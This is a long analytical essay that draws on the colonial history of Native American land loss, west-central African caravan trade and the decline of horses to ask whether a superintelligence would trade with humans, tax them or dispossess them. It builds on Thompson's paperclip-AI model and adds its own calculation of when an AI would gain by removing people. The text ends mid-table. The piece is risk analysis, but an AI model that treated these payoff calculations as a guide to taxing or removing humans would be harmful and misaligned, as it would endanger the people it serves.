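In an invented example, fighting costs each side 10, negotiating costs each side 1, and the nation could win back land worth 6 to either of them. The nation gains 10 − 1 − 6 = 3 from a deal, and the settlers gain 10 − 1 + 6 = 15, so the settlers would pay up to 15 to avoid a war. If taxpayers provide the settlers with an army, fighting costs the settlers only 1, and the nation can expect to win back land worth only 1. The nation's gain from a deal rises to 8 because it now expects to win less by fighting, and the settlers' gain falls to 1. A deal is still better than war for both sides, but the settlers will now pay at most 1 for it.

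So when one side can easily take what it wants by force, the other gets a very low price, but war doesn't necessarily follow. The two sides fight only if something else goes wrong. They may misjudge each other's strength or doubt that the other will keep a bargain. Anderson and McChesney emphasise a third explanation, that the people who choose war may not be the ones who pay for it.

### From treaties to battles

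Their evidence is a count of treaties and battles over time. According to a summary by the journalist John Tierney, quoted in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties with Indigenous nations far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War, battles rose sharply while treaties stopped. Truth on the Market's *Raid or Trade?*, another summary of the article, puts the end of the peaceful period at about 1830.

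Anderson and McChesney link the change to the growth of a standing army. Settlers who had to do their own fighting, or rely on a local militia, had good reason to negotiate. Once the whole country paid for a professional army, settlers and railway companies could lobby Washington to take land for them. War could also advance officers' careers, and the two economists wrote that professional soldiers can gain from it "even if fighting is a negative-sum act for the population as a whole".

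The shift towards war is well established, but the evidence that the army caused it is weaker. The timing fits poorly, because Tierney dates the standing army to the Mexican War of the 1840s and DiLorenzo dates it to 1865, both after 1830. History News Network's *When Numbers Make Bad History* also objects that a small regular army does not show that a country seldom used force, because for decades the United States raised armed men from wherever it could when it needed them. Another post on the site, *False Premises in a False Narrative Built on False Evidence* (2010), rejects DiLorenzo's account outright.

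Counts of treaties and battles are also a crude measure of peace. In 1835 a group of Cherokee who were willing to leave Georgia signed the Treaty of New Echota. The Cherokee Nation protested that the treaty was invalid, but the army marched the people who had stayed to Oklahoma. The counts would include this as one treaty and no battle.

At the other end of the period, the number of new treaties fell to zero because Congress ended treaty-making in 1871. The House of Representatives resented having to fund agreements it had no part in making. Carlos, Feir and Redish point out in *Indigenous Nations and the Development of the U.S. Economy* that the government went on acquiring land through presidential orders and ordinary laws.

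The number of battles also depends on the list used. Carlos and her co-authors map 101 battles from a list of 160 major ones and warn that the list vastly understates the violence. They cite a later study of military records that covers more than 1,800 violent incidents between 1830 and 1897.

Other things changed as the frontier moved west. Anderson and McChesney thought negotiation was harder where nations' property rights were less clearly defined, which they believed was more common in the West. A later book by Anderson repeats the argument about the army. In a review of it for the Independent Institute, Ronald Trosper complains that Anderson's school of economics focuses so much on institutions that it neglects simpler causes of Indigenous poverty, such as the outright taking of property.

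Benson's study gives the general idea some support from outside the colonial setting. He applies the model to wars between Indigenous nations on the Great Plains, where horses and guns reached some groups earlier than others. Those groups could fight more easily, and he argues that this helps explain when neighbours traded and when they raided. People in the region also fought before Europeans arrived. At Crow Creek, in what is now South Dakota, attackers killed about 500 villagers around 1325, during a long contest over farmland. Being able to fight more easily seems to have encouraged raiding among people with very different cultures, though all of them were human.

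If Anderson and McChesney are right about the army, one cause of these wars might not apply to a superintelligence, because a single AI system would have no taxpayers to fund the fighting and no officers seeking promotion. But a buyer that could easily take something by force could still offer less for it, and that would be the larger worry for people hoping to sell to a far stronger buyer.

### What the threat of force did to the price

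In his master's thesis, *The elasticity of force*, Wood (1992) tested this effect on treaties between the United States and Indigenous nations. He concluded that the government used its superior military strength to pay less for land. Anderson chaired the thesis committee, so the thesis is not fully independent of Anderson's work.

Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo, in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, treat raiding and trading as combined rather than as alternatives, because settlers often did both to the same people. In their model, the settlers first decide how much violence to use, which includes threats and settling in ways that drive off game and spread disease. The nation decides how hard to resist. The settlers then offer a payment for the land, and if the nation refuses, the two go to war.

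A simplified version without the opening violence shows how the price works. Let *B* be what living on the land is worth to the nation, and *V* what the land is worth to the settlers. Let *p* be the settlers' chance of winning a war, and *g* a number from 0 to 1 for how much the nation values the settlers' payment. Refusing an offer is worth (1 − *p*)*B* to the nation, since it keeps the land only if it wins. Accepting a payment *M* is worth *gM*. The smallest payment the nation will accept is therefore

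*M* = (1 − *p*)*B* / *g*

As *p* approaches 1, the payment *M* falls to zero, however much the land means to the people living on it. The settlers prefer paying to fighting when *V* − *M* > *pV*, which simplifies to *V* > *B*/*g*. This condition doesn't depend on *p*, the settlers' chance of winning. Military superiority therefore lowers the price, but whether there is war depends on how the two sides value the land and the payment.

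This fits one of the paper's main results, that the two sides are more likely to avoid all-out war if the land's monetary value to the settlers exceeds the nation's attachment to it, adjusted for how dependent the nation is on the settlers' economy. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo suggest that wars may have become more common further west partly because settlers there were less able to make nations dependent on them.

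In the full model, the settlers use violence before negotiating so that they can pay less. If outsiders make it easier for the nation to resist, the settlers use less violence and pay more, even though they remain the stronger side. The paper's example of such outside help is the US military veterans who joined the protests at Standing Rock against the Dakota Access Pipeline.

This result comes from a model and isn't based on data, but it agrees with the record in New Zealand, where humanitarians had some influence while Māori could still fight. People facing a superintelligence would need allies whose help made a difference to it, and those allies might have to be other AI systems.

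### Land cessions county by county

Most of the process by which nations lost their land took place outside battle. For a 2022 study in the Journal of Economic History, Carlos and colleagues recorded the first year in which a nation gave up any land in each of 1,855 present-day counties. They also recorded the density of settlers in each county and in neighbouring counties at the start of every decade.

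The share of these counties with at least one transfer rose from 3% in the 1790s to 34% in the 1810s, 50% in the 1820s, 74% in the 1840s and 92% in the 1860s. (It reaches 100% by 1871 only because the sample leaves out counties where the first transfer came later.) Treaties still far outnumbered battles in the 1820s, when half of the counties had already had a transfer, so a decade that looks peaceful in Anderson and McChesney's counts could be one of heavy losses.

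The study then estimates how the chance of a first transfer in a given decade varied with settlement in neighbouring counties, holding constant the county's size and the number of settlers already inside it. A transfer was more likely when a neighbouring county had settlers, even if it was only thinly settled. This doesn't prove that the neighbouring settlers caused the transfer, because settlers may have gathered beside good land or beside land they expected the government to acquire soon. The estimate can't fully separate these possibilities.

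But the history makes a causal link plausible. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson wrote that the government would rather send soldiers against intruders on Indigenous land than pay for a war on the intruders' behalf. An 1807 law allowed the army to remove squatters, but officials rarely used it. The settler population grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870, and squatters became a political force. From 1830 Congress gave them the first right to buy the land they occupied, at the minimum price.

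Terms got worse as well. The political scientist Arthur Spirling scored 595 agreements and other documents from 1784 to 1911 by how far they used conciliatory words such as "peace" or harsh ones such as "relinquish", and found that the language hardened over the nineteenth century. Harsh wording is only a rough sign of a bad deal, but Carlos and her co-authors point out that settler pressure could have helped the nations by making their land more valuable, and it evidently did not.

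Signed agreements didn't always protect Native land either. In 1851 more than 100 nations in California agreed to give up about 66.5 million acres and keep about 8.5 million. The Senate rejected the treaties, partly because some of the reserved land held minerals, and the nations lost all of the land without compensation. Elsewhere the government acquired more land after earlier transfers, and some counties went through five separate transfers.

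For these reasons the study follows the historian Stuart Banner in placing land deals on a spectrum from free exchange to outright theft, with no sharp line between them. Location mattered too. In Michigan only 651 of roughly 8,000 people moved west when officials pressed them to, probably because settlers wanted land there less than land in Georgia.

Both sides of the online argument were partly right. Europeans and Native Americans traded extensively for more than two centuries, but trade did not prevent dispossession once the government could take land cheaply.

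### Where colonisers taxed people and where they settled

All of this evidence comes from one country. In *Reversal of Fortune* (2002), the economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson compared how prosperous former European colonies around the world were in 1500 with their income in 1995. They measured prosperity in 1500 by the share of people living in towns and by population per unit of farmland.

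Former colonies that were more prosperous in 1500, judged by urbanization and population density, tended to be poorer in 1995. Among 41 of them, an urban share ten percentage points lower in 1500 went with roughly twice the income per person. In a larger group of 91, a population density 10% higher in 1500 went with an income about 4% lower.

Their explanation is based on how densely populated a place was when colonisers arrived. Colonisers could tax a dense population or force it to work, often through a tribute system that local rulers had already built, as in Mexico and Peru. Where few people lived, Europeans settled in large numbers and wrote laws that protected their own property, as in Australia and Canada. This is close to Wolfe's distinction between colonisers who wanted labour and those who wanted land, with statistics to support it.

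The numbers measure modern income, however, not how colonisers treated people. That treatment is the proposed link between population density in 1500 and income five centuries later, but many other things happened in between. Estimates of population in 1500 are also rough, especially for the Americas.

Other economists dispute the reversal itself. Areej Chanda, Justin Cook and Louis Putterman found that it disappears when they track people instead of places, because the descendants of populations that were prosperous in 1500 still tend to be better off wherever they now live. Carlos and colleagues cite work by Maloney and Caicedo on states and provinces across the Americas, which found that the areas with the most people before colonisation are still the most populous and the richest. Carlos and colleagues' own comparison of small areas within the United States gives a similar result for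 total population. They find a reversal only in the Indigenous population, which is now small in the areas where it used to be large.

These criticisms weaken the claim about national wealth more than the claim that colonisers taxed dense populations and settled among sparse ones, which fits much other history. But a large population protected people from replacement mainly because their work was worth taking. A superintelligence with no use for human work would not have that reason to keep humans, even though there are about eight billion of them.

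## What economic models say about trading with or preying on the weaker side

Someone who does everything better than a neighbour can still gain by trading with that neighbour. Economists call this comparative advantage, and David Ricardo set out the reasoning formally in 1817. People who expect humans to do fine alongside very capable AI often rely on it to answer the worry that a superintelligence would have no use for human work.

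### Trade with someone who does everything better

Suppose that in an hour an AI can make either 100 designs or 100 meals, and a human can make either 1 design or 10 meals. The AI is a hundred times better at designs and ten times better at meals. (An AI would not eat the meals, but they can stand for any routine product that it wants.)

Whether the AI and the human can gain from trade depends on what each gives up to make a meal. The AI gives up one design per meal, and the human gives up a tenth of a design. So both are better off trading at any rate between a tenth of a design and one design per meal. At half a design per meal, the human cooks for an hour and trades the ten meals for 5 designs, when an hour of designing would have produced only 1. The AI trades away 5 designs instead of giving up 10 to make the meals itself, so it saves 5 designs for every hour the human works.

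In 2026 the economics site Econlib published an optimistic essay along these lines. Its example is a master weaver in nineteenth-century Lancashire who could wind bobbins faster than any apprentice, but left the winding to the apprentice because the weaver's time was worth more at the loom. Likewise, as long as computing power stays scarce, an AI would do better to leave some jobs to people.

The essay notes that comparative advantage doesn't determine how the two sides divide the gain. It cites a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which wages converge on the cost of the computing power needed to replicate a worker's skills. In the example above, if the AI could run an extra machine that made ten meals an hour for the equivalent of 2 designs, it would give no more than 2 designs for an hour of the human's work. The cost of running a system as capable as GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat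 model, fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024. The essay predicts that the physical limits of chips and the demand for electricity will keep computing power scarce, but it doesn't estimate how far wages could fall before those limits take hold.

The theorem implies that people would still have something to do, but it doesn't guarantee that the work would buy enough food. The forum post *On comparative advantage and AGI* discusses an online tool that Seb Krier of Google DeepMind built to show how comparative advantage works between humans and AIs. The post asks how people who own no capital would survive if AI outcompeted their labour.

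### Counting the land

The human in the example also needs land to grow food on. Suppose the AI could cover that land with solar panels and computers, and so make 20 extra designs for each hour the human would have worked. Trade is worth only 5 designs an hour to the AI, so it gains more by taking the land. A lower price for the meals would not change this, because even ten free meals would save the AI only 10 designs.

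This is consistent with Ricardo, who showed that two parties do better by trading than by keeping to themselves but did not consider what one could gain by robbing the other. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, another forum post, makes this point by imagining a dictator of England who conquers Portugal and orders its people to make wine and cloth. The dictator should still give each country the work it is relatively best at, but whether the Portuguese benefit depends entirely on what he wants for them. The post adds that a conqueror can sometimes take both labour and land.

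In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to the Americas. Europeans could have gained by trading peacefully with Native Americans and leaving them their land, but he notes that "their labor wasn't necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on". This restates the distinction between settler and extractive colonialism in terms of trade theory.

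Yudkowsky mainly argues against the hope that an AI would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that captured all the rest would give up very little by sparing it. Yudkowsky answers that a man with $170 billion won't hand a stranger $77, the same fraction of his fortune, merely because he can afford to. That is a good reply if the AI doesn't care about people at all. But if it cares even slightly, that could be enough to save them, because it would give up so little.

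*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives an example with a much wider gap. A person uses 10,000 joules of energy to make a video, and the AI trades two hamburgers for it, using 5 joules to make each one. Since the AI would have used 20 joules to make the video itself, it saves 10. But with the person's 10,000 joules it could have made 500 videos. Taking the energy would gain the AI a thousand times as much as the trade, so even with a 1 in 500 chance of success, it would do better on average by trying to take the energy than by trading, provided that it lost only the trade if it failed.

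The post also suggests why rich countries today seldom treat poor ones this way. Most of a modern country's value lies in its people and infrastructure. An invader would damage both, then have to win over the people and rebuild the infrastructure. War is also risky, and the invader's own elites and voters might object. Much of this did not apply to colonial land grabs, since a settler who wanted pasture did not need the people living on it.

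### Thompson's paperclip maker

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, assumes an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants only to make paperclips. Paperclips need zinc, and humans own the zinc. He then weakens the humans' position step by step and works out at each step whether the AI would pay for the zinc or take it.

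An earlier version appeared in November 2025. *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, welcomed it and complained that people who predict AI doom had not produced formal models of their own, but added that no single paper should count as the last word.

At the start, human governments can still punish the AI. It would gain most by stealing unpunished, but it would rather trade than steal and lose its computing power or internet access as a penalty, so it trades whenever it expects theft to be punished. Humans will punish a theft only if it hurts them more than enforcement would, so they may let small thefts go. Māori were in roughly the humans' position when they signed the Treaty of Waitangi.

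Thompson then assumes that the AI is too strong to punish but has equally strong rivals nearby. If it takes everything, people move some of their zinc production into a rival's territory. It may therefore "skim", taking little enough that they stay. He calls this a "market for theft", in which AIs compete by stealing less.

Colonised peoples sometimes benefited from such competition. The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, dealt with both France and Britain for generations, and each power courted them with gifts because it feared losing them to the other. After Britain conquered New France in 1760, its commander, Jeffery Amherst, cut back the gifts to Native nations, and many of them went to war in 1763. Rivals can also collude, which Thompson mentions as one way for people to lose the option to leave. In the 1880s the European powers agreed on rules for dividing Africa. People who lived from a particular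 piece of land could not take it with them when they fled, so Thompson's assumption about moving production is optimistic.

### A ruler with no rivals

The most important part of Thompson's paper concerns a single AI that people can neither punish nor escape. He borrows from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a bandit who permanently controls a territory has reason to stop looting it, because if he takes everything, people stop producing and there is less to take next year. Olson called the bandit's stake in his subjects' output an "encompassing interest."

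In Thompson's model, the AI can steal, tax or trade. Taxing always brings it more than trading, so the choice is between stealing and taxing. If it steals, it gets a large amount *S* in the first period and only a small amount *s* in every later period, because people no longer bother to produce much. If it taxes, it gets a moderate amount *T* in every period, where *S* > *T* > *s*.

The choice depends on the AI's patience, which Thompson represents by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. A payoff in the next period is worth δ times as much as the same payoff now, a payoff two periods away is worth δ² times as much, and so on. An AI with δ near 1 cares about the distant future almost as much as about today. Adding up all the periods, taxing forever is worth

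*T* / (1 − δ)

and stealing is worth

*S* + δ*s* / (1 − δ).

The AI prefers taxing if the first amount is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives *T* ≥ *S* − δ*S* + δ*s*, which rearranges to

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The right-hand side is what the AI gains today by stealing instead of taxing. The left-hand side is the drop in its take after the first period, discounted by one period.

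If stealing brings 20 at first and 2 in each later period, while taxing brings 6 in every period, the condition becomes 18δ ≥ 14, so the AI taxes only if δ is at least about 0.78. An AI with δ = 0.95 values taxing at 6 / 0.05 = 120 and stealing at 20 + 38 = 58, so it taxes. An AI with δ = 0.5 values taxing at 12 and stealing at 22, so it steals.

Thompson thinks a superintelligence would probably be patient, because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. He expects it to rule like a "rational autocrat", and it might bind itself to a fixed tax rate so that people would dare to produce more. He also warns against a proposal to make AI safer by training it to care only about the short term, since such an AI would have more reason to seize everything at once.

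Spanish Mexico and Peru partly resemble the model. The conquerors looted gold first, then lived off tribute and forced labour. But Spain did not act as one patient ruler. The Crown gave individual colonists the right to tribute and labour from particular towns, and many took as much as they could while they held that right. The Crown had a longer-term interest in its subjects, as well as religious and political motives, and in 1542 it passed laws to restrain the colonists. Those in Peru rebelled and killed the viceroy.

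The Congo Free State is harder to reconcile with the idea that ownership makes rulers moderate. King Leopold II of Belgium personally controlled the whole territory, which should have given him an encompassing interest in its people. But he expected rubber plantations elsewhere to undercut his wild rubber, so he had reason to extract it quickly. His agents served only a few years and earned more by collecting more. A superintelligence might not have this problem with its agents, but it could still have only a temporary use for people and, like Leopold, extract what it could from them quickly.

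Thompson's argument also depends on people continuing to produce something the AI wants. He gives comparative advantage as the reason they would, since an AI with better uses for its computing power would let humans make the zinc and then tax them. This reasoning has the same gap as the example of the designs and meals, because the AI might have a better use for whatever the humans live on.

### Selling to bandits on credit

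In Thompson's bleakest setting, an AI gets only one chance to take what people have, so it has no long-term interest in them. He thinks people could still protect themselves by producing almost nothing until the AI paid in advance. The idea comes from *Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007), a historical study of west central Africa in the second half of the nineteenth century.

Caravans, typically of 70 or 80 people, travelled from the Angolan coast and nearby areas to buy ivory, beeswax and wild rubber from villages in the interior. They controlled the supply of guns, could choose which villages to attack and could leave before anyone organised a pursuit, so they were often strong enough to steal what they had come to buy. The villagers could hardly retaliate, and refusing to trade would not have stopped a robbery.

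The villagers could control how much they kept in stock. In an invented example, a caravan earns 8 by staying home, 12 by trading, 15 by plundering a full village and 3 by plundering a nearly empty one. If the villagers pile up ivory, the caravan robs them. If they keep only what they need to live on, it stays home and nobody gains from trade. Credit solved this problem. The caravan paid in cloth, alcohol or tobacco for ivory that nobody had collected yet, and came back for it months or years later. This left no stock of ivory to steal. With a discount factor of δ, the caravan does better by trading on credit than by staying home if 12δ is more than 8, so δ must be above two-thirds.

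Some villages held much of their wealth in livestock and enslaved people, which they could not hide or delay producing. Leeson argues that these villages demanded tribute before they would trade, and that tribute from patient caravans helped make up for losses to impatient ones. If plundering such a village is worth 9 to a caravan, a patient caravan with δ = 0.9 values trade on credit at 10.8 and would pay up to 1.8 for access. An impatient one with δ = 0.7 values the credit deal at 8.4, so it attacks.

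Leeson relies on the reports of about 20 European travellers, and the pattern in them supports his argument. Credit rarely appears in accounts from the first half of the century, when caravan traders mostly wanted slaves, but appears often after ivory, rubber and wax became more important. He reports that by the end of the century, producers in the remote interior supplied close to $4 million a year in legal exports from Angola alone.

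That same pattern shows the method's limit. Villagers could put off hunting elephants, but caravans that wanted captives could seize the villagers themselves, so credit did little to protect them. Whatley and Gillezeau estimate that between 1701 and 1850 the slave trade took 10.1 million people across the Atlantic from Africa's West and West Central coasts, a region with about 28 million inhabitants in 1700. Credit could also put people in danger. When a chief could not pay his debt, one trader seized ten men and ten goats. Austin (2009), in *Factor markets in Nieboer conditions pre-colonial West-Africa, c. 1500-c. 1900*, found that lenders in neighbouring West Africa mostly dealt within networks of trust or took people as security for loans. Lending to near strangers on a promise may therefore have been less common elsewhere.

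Thompson's version has a similar weakness. His AI pays in advance if β ≥ *I* / *E*, where β is its discount factor between payment and delivery, *E* is its gain from trade and *I* is its gain from ignoring people and doing something else. If the alternative is almost as good as trade, the AI ignores them. Thompson treats that as a poor but bearable outcome in which people live at subsistence level. But subsistence requires land, water and sunlight, which already exist, so people can't withhold them by refusing to work, and an AI that wanted them would resemble the caravans that came for slaves.

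### Adding the option to remove people

In Thompson's model, the stronger side can take what people produce but can't replace the people. The calculation below, which is not from his paper, adds the option of replacing them and uses invented numbers.

Suppose the AI can pay a one-time cost *K* to remove the humans and use their land and energy for something else, which earns it *R* in every period from the next one onwards. Removal is then worth

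δ*R* / (1 − δ) − *K*.

Keep the earlier numbers, with *S* = 20, *T* = 6 and *s* = 2, and let *R* be 10. At δ = 0.95, removal is worth 190 − *K* and taxing is worth 120. So the AI removes the humans if doing so costs less than 70. (If it also seized their existing stock on the way, the limit would be 90.)

With *K* set at 40, the AI's choice depends on its patience as follows:

| δ | Tax forever | Steal | Remove (*K* = 40) | Best for the AI |
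|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 12 | 22 | −30 | Steal |
| 0.85 | 40 | 31 | 17 | Tax |
| 0.95 | 120 | 58 | 150 | Remove |
| 0.99 | 600 | 218 | 950 | Remove |

In Thompson's model, an AI's patience always helps humans, but here it helps them up to a point and then harms them. A very impatient AI steals, a moderately patient one taxes, and an AI with δ above 0.92 removes them, because it cares enough about the future to give up 40 now for an extra 4 per period later. If the AI had to give up less than 8 to remove humans, taxing would not be its best choice at any level of patience.

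This reversal happens only if *R* is larger than *T*. If the AI gains more from taxing people than it would from having their land and energy without them, it never gains by removing them, and Thompson's conclusion stands. The disagreement therefore depends mostly on two quantities that nobody knows. Better technology would probably raise *R* and lower *K*. It might also raise *T* by making people more productive, but it's hard to see why human output would keep growing faster than the AI's output from the same resources.

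The calculation leaves out some things that favour humans. An AI that was unsure what people might be worth later could hesitate to do something irreversible. If it could earn more by spending the 40 elsewhere, such as in space, it would do that first, though this only postpones the problem. Less favourably, the calculation treats humanity as one block, while a real ruler could tax some people and clear others off the land, as the United States did when it pressed nations in Georgia much harder than those in Michigan.

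In his conclusion, Thompson asks whether an AI might enslave people, and answers that a patient owner would feed them, educate them and give them medical care if this raised their output. This assumes that replacing them costs more than looking after them, which wasn't true on many Caribbean sugar plantations. Deaths there exceeded births for much of the slavery period, and planters kept up the workforce by buying more captives from Africa. After Parliament banned British traders from supplying captives in 1807, planters had more reason to keep alive the people they already held.

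Thompson also considers an AI that doesn't need anything humans make but harms them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, and that the greater the harm, the harder they would try to find a way to pay. But people may be desperate to pay and still be unable to. In the example with *K* = 40 and δ = 0.95, they could match the value of removal by handing over 7.5 per period instead of 6. At δ = 0.99 they would have to hand over 9.5, nearly everything the AI could earn without them, and still have enough left to live on. Thompson mentions the fear that an AI would want the resources people live on, but he never gives his AI the option of removing people to use them.

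The settler colonies fit the extended model better than Thompson's. A sheep farmer in New South Wales could earn more from wool than the local people could have paid him, so *R* was well above *T*. *K* was higher in New Zealand, where Māori could fight back, than in Australia. A taxpayer-funded army lowered *K* for American settlers. In densely farmed Mexico and Peru, *T* was high.

Both models base their predictions on income and cost alone, leaving out greed for status, revenge and sympathy. An AI without the human drives that made conquerors cruel could therefore still clear people off the land if doing so brought in more income than it cost.

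### Ants

People who doubt that an AI would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. In *We don't trade with ants*, Katja Grace (2023) argues that this is a bad comparison because it mistakes the reason humans don't trade with ants. Humans can step on ants whenever they like, but most of what ants could do for humans can't be taken by force.

Ants could clean the inside of pipes, chase other insects off crops, carry glue into cracks or report smoke inside a wall. Grace estimates that a million ants would need about 2 kilograms of food a day, and that $5 of sugar might be enough to hire them. They could probably clear the crumbs off a small cafeteria's floor, which would cost more than $5 if a person did it. Both sides would also benefit from a simpler agreement in which the ants left a house in exchange for a plate of honey in the garden. Humans don't make these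 deals because they can't explain them to the ants, and the ants might not remember them.

An AI could talk to people, so she concludes that the main obstacle to trade between humans and ants would not exist between AI and humans. She concedes that ants can do things humans can't, while an AI might eventually do everything humans can, which would make people less useful to it than ants could be to people. But she doesn't think this has to happen as soon as AI becomes powerful, and she thinks people might have niche uses for a while.

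Critics answer that communication isn't enough for trade. People can give dogs orders and rewards, yet they own dogs instead of trading with them. Over thousands of years they also bred wolves into animals that suited them better, and an AI could presumably design its ideal worker much faster. Even if it could explain to a human exactly what it wanted done, it might still find it cheaper to build a machine for the job.

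The colonial record supports the critics. Conquerors could talk with the people they conquered, often within weeks. Cortés relied on Malintzin, an enslaved Indigenous woman who spoke both Nahuatl and Mayan, and her translations helped him recruit allies and conquer. Grace is right that a shared language makes deals possible, and fur traders and Native hunters used one to trade for generations. But when settlers wanted the land more than anything its inhabitants could sell them, a shared language mostly let the settlers ask for the land before they took it.

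### Horses

Horses are a closer comparison than ants because people relied on them. The historian Matthew Lowenstein wrote a Hoover Institution working paper on the rise and fall of horses. He told an interviewer that he wanted to persuade people to take the danger from AI seriously, so he was not a neutral observer.

For most of the past 6,000 years, better technology meant more work for horses. Early in the Industrial Revolution some people predicted that railways would make horses obsolete, but railways carried so many more goods and passengers that demand rose for horses to haul them the last few miles. Then cars, trucks and tractors arrived, and by about 1920 machines could do almost everything a horse did. The number of horses in the United States rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920 (Albrecht 2026, *You are not a horse*), but only about 3 million farm horses and mules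 were left by 1960.

Nobody set out to wipe out horses, and many people were fond of them. Lowenstein attributes their decline to the huge amounts of land they took up. Around 1915, American farmers used roughly a quarter of their harvested cropland to grow feed for horses and mules. Once tractors could do the ploughing, that land was worth more for other purposes. Horses could always have found work at a low enough wage, but that wage would not have paid for their feed. In terms of the calculation above, *T* fell below what the land could earn without the horses.

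Lowenstein concludes that neither trade nor competition among several superintelligences would probably save people, which contradicts Thompson on both points. The history of horses also suggests that people could benefit from AI for a long time before it stopped needing them, and that a period of rising wages would be weak evidence about what came next.

Albrecht, an economist, argues that human workers are in a very different position from horses, which basically had one job, while people have many. When machines make something cheaper, consumers spend the savings on other things, which often involve human work. As Americans spent less of their income on manufactured goods, they spent more on healthcare, education and restaurants. He calculates that even if AI took over 85% of the economy and workers received only 30% of the remaining spending, labour would still get 0.15 × 0.30 = 4.5%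 of the total. He thinks that share could amount to a lot of money in a much larger economy.

This is a strong argument against the idea that AI will soon leave everyone without work. It applies much less to a superintelligence that has taken control, because it assumes that humans still have the money and want to spend it on one another. *AGI will not make labor worthless* makes a similar assumption when it argues that people won't share the fate of horses partly because they will control the wealth that automation creates. People, unlike horses, own the land that feeds them, but Native nations also held land, and they lost it because other people wanted it.

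A few million horses survived, but this does not support the argument from trade. *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that most of them live with people who like them. It argues that humans could not stay useful to a superintelligence, which would find better uses for the same matter and energy, so human survival would depend on whether the superintelligence cared about us.

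## What psychology shows about shared human nature as a restraint

Human conquerors were at least capable of caring about the people they conquered. Research on why people hurt outsiders, and what stops them, gives some idea of how much this capacity protects people.

### Generosity at home and hostility abroad

In 2007 the economists Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles published a model in which kindness and hostility evolve together. Each person in the simulated population is either altruistic or not, and either parochial or tolerant. Altruists make personal sacrifices to benefit their group. Parochial people avoid peaceful dealings with other groups and provoke harmful fights with them.

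Altruism or parochialism alone is a handicap. Altruists give up resources for benefits that everyone shares, and parochial people lose the benefits of trade. But groups in which many people have both traits tend to win wars and grow while the losing groups shrink. In the simulations, the two traits could spread only together. The population swings between peaceful periods, when tolerant non-altruists are most common, and warlike periods with more parochial altruists. *Parochial Altruism* (Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann, 2016) describes the combination as "in-group love" and "out-group hate", and traces the idea back to Darwin.

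If this is right, a conquistador's loyalty to his comrades and his readiness to slaughter strangers had a common origin, and an AI without that evolutionary history might have neither. But *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues, 2025) reports that critics attacked the assumptions Choi and Bowles used to fit their model to human prehistory, and that most scholars now find it implausible as an account of genetic evolution. The model could still describe how people's preferences change within a lifetime or over a few generations of war or peace. *The demography of human warfare can drive sex differences in altruism* says there is "mixed" evidence that loyalty to one's group and hostility to outsiders occur together.

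Around 1970 the psychologist Henri Tajfel divided Bristol schoolboys into groups on trivial grounds, such as which of two painters they preferred. Each boy then split money between other boys, knowing only which group each recipient belonged to. The boys favoured their own group, and to widen its lead over the other group they often gave it less money than they could have. So people can favour their own group without any history of conflict.

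Böhm and his co-authors wanted to measure generosity and group bias separately. They describe a person's preferences with the formula

*u* = *x* + *αx*ᵢ + *γx*ₒ

where *x* is the person's own payoff, *x*ᵢ is the payoff of someone in the same group and *x*ₒ is the payoff of an outsider. The number *α* is the weight the person gives to insiders, and *γ* is the weight given to outsiders. Someone with *γ* below *α* favours insiders, and someone with *γ* below zero would pay to make an outsider worse off. Many earlier experiments had people divide money between themselves and others. A completely selfish person keeps everything in such a test, so insiders and outsiders both get nothing and the person looks unbiased. The new test adds choices between an insider and an outsider in which the chooser gains nothing either way.

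Researchers ran five studies with 1,121 people, including German football fans, American Democrats and Republicans, and the Nyangatom, a small-scale society in Ethiopia that regularly fights its neighbours. In 43% of about 2,150 measurements, people were generous and treated insiders and outsiders about equally. The types the researchers call strongly parochial made up at most 6%. In four of the five studies, more generous people were less biased, the opposite of what the phrase "parochial altruism" suggests. Among the Nyangatom, generosity and bias were unrelated.

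Conflict changed people's preferences, though not quite as Choi and Bowles predicted. Nyangatom near the border were much more likely than those in the interior to have taken part in recent violence (54% against 16%). They were also more generous to other Nyangatom, but no more biased against the enemy group. Americans were slightly more biased against whichever group they saw as most in conflict with their own, but no more generous to insiders. Choi and Bowles's model doesn't allow for people who feel differently about different outsiders.

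The Spanish treated the Tlaxcalans, who became their allies, very differently from the Mexica, and colonizers often grew more hostile toward the people they were fighting as a war went on. An AI without this tendency would not come to hate people because they resisted it. That would make it less dangerous than human conquerors, but only if hatred caused much of the harm they did.

### Harm for gain and harm as punishment

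Dehumanisation means seeing other people as less than fully human. According to a long-standing hypothesis, people have moral inhibitions against hurting fellow humans, and dehumanising the victims removes those inhibitions. Writers on the subject often use colonial conquest as an example. If they are right, shared humanity was a restraint that conquerors had to overcome before they could treat the people they conquered as they did.

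The psychologists Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017), in *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, argued that this applies to only one kind of violence. People do instrumental violence for gain, without necessarily wanting the victim to suffer. They do moral violence because they think the victim deserves it. Rai and his co-authors measured dehumanisation by asking how far a person could plan, feel pain, love or hate, and averaged the answers on a scale from 1 to 5. They ran five online experiments with Americans:

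| Participants | Harm for gain | Harm that seems deserved |
|---|---|---|
| 187 | People who saw less humanity in sweatshop workers and laboratory animals approved more of using them (correlation −0.39) | No link for executing murderers or killing enemy soldiers (−0.01) |
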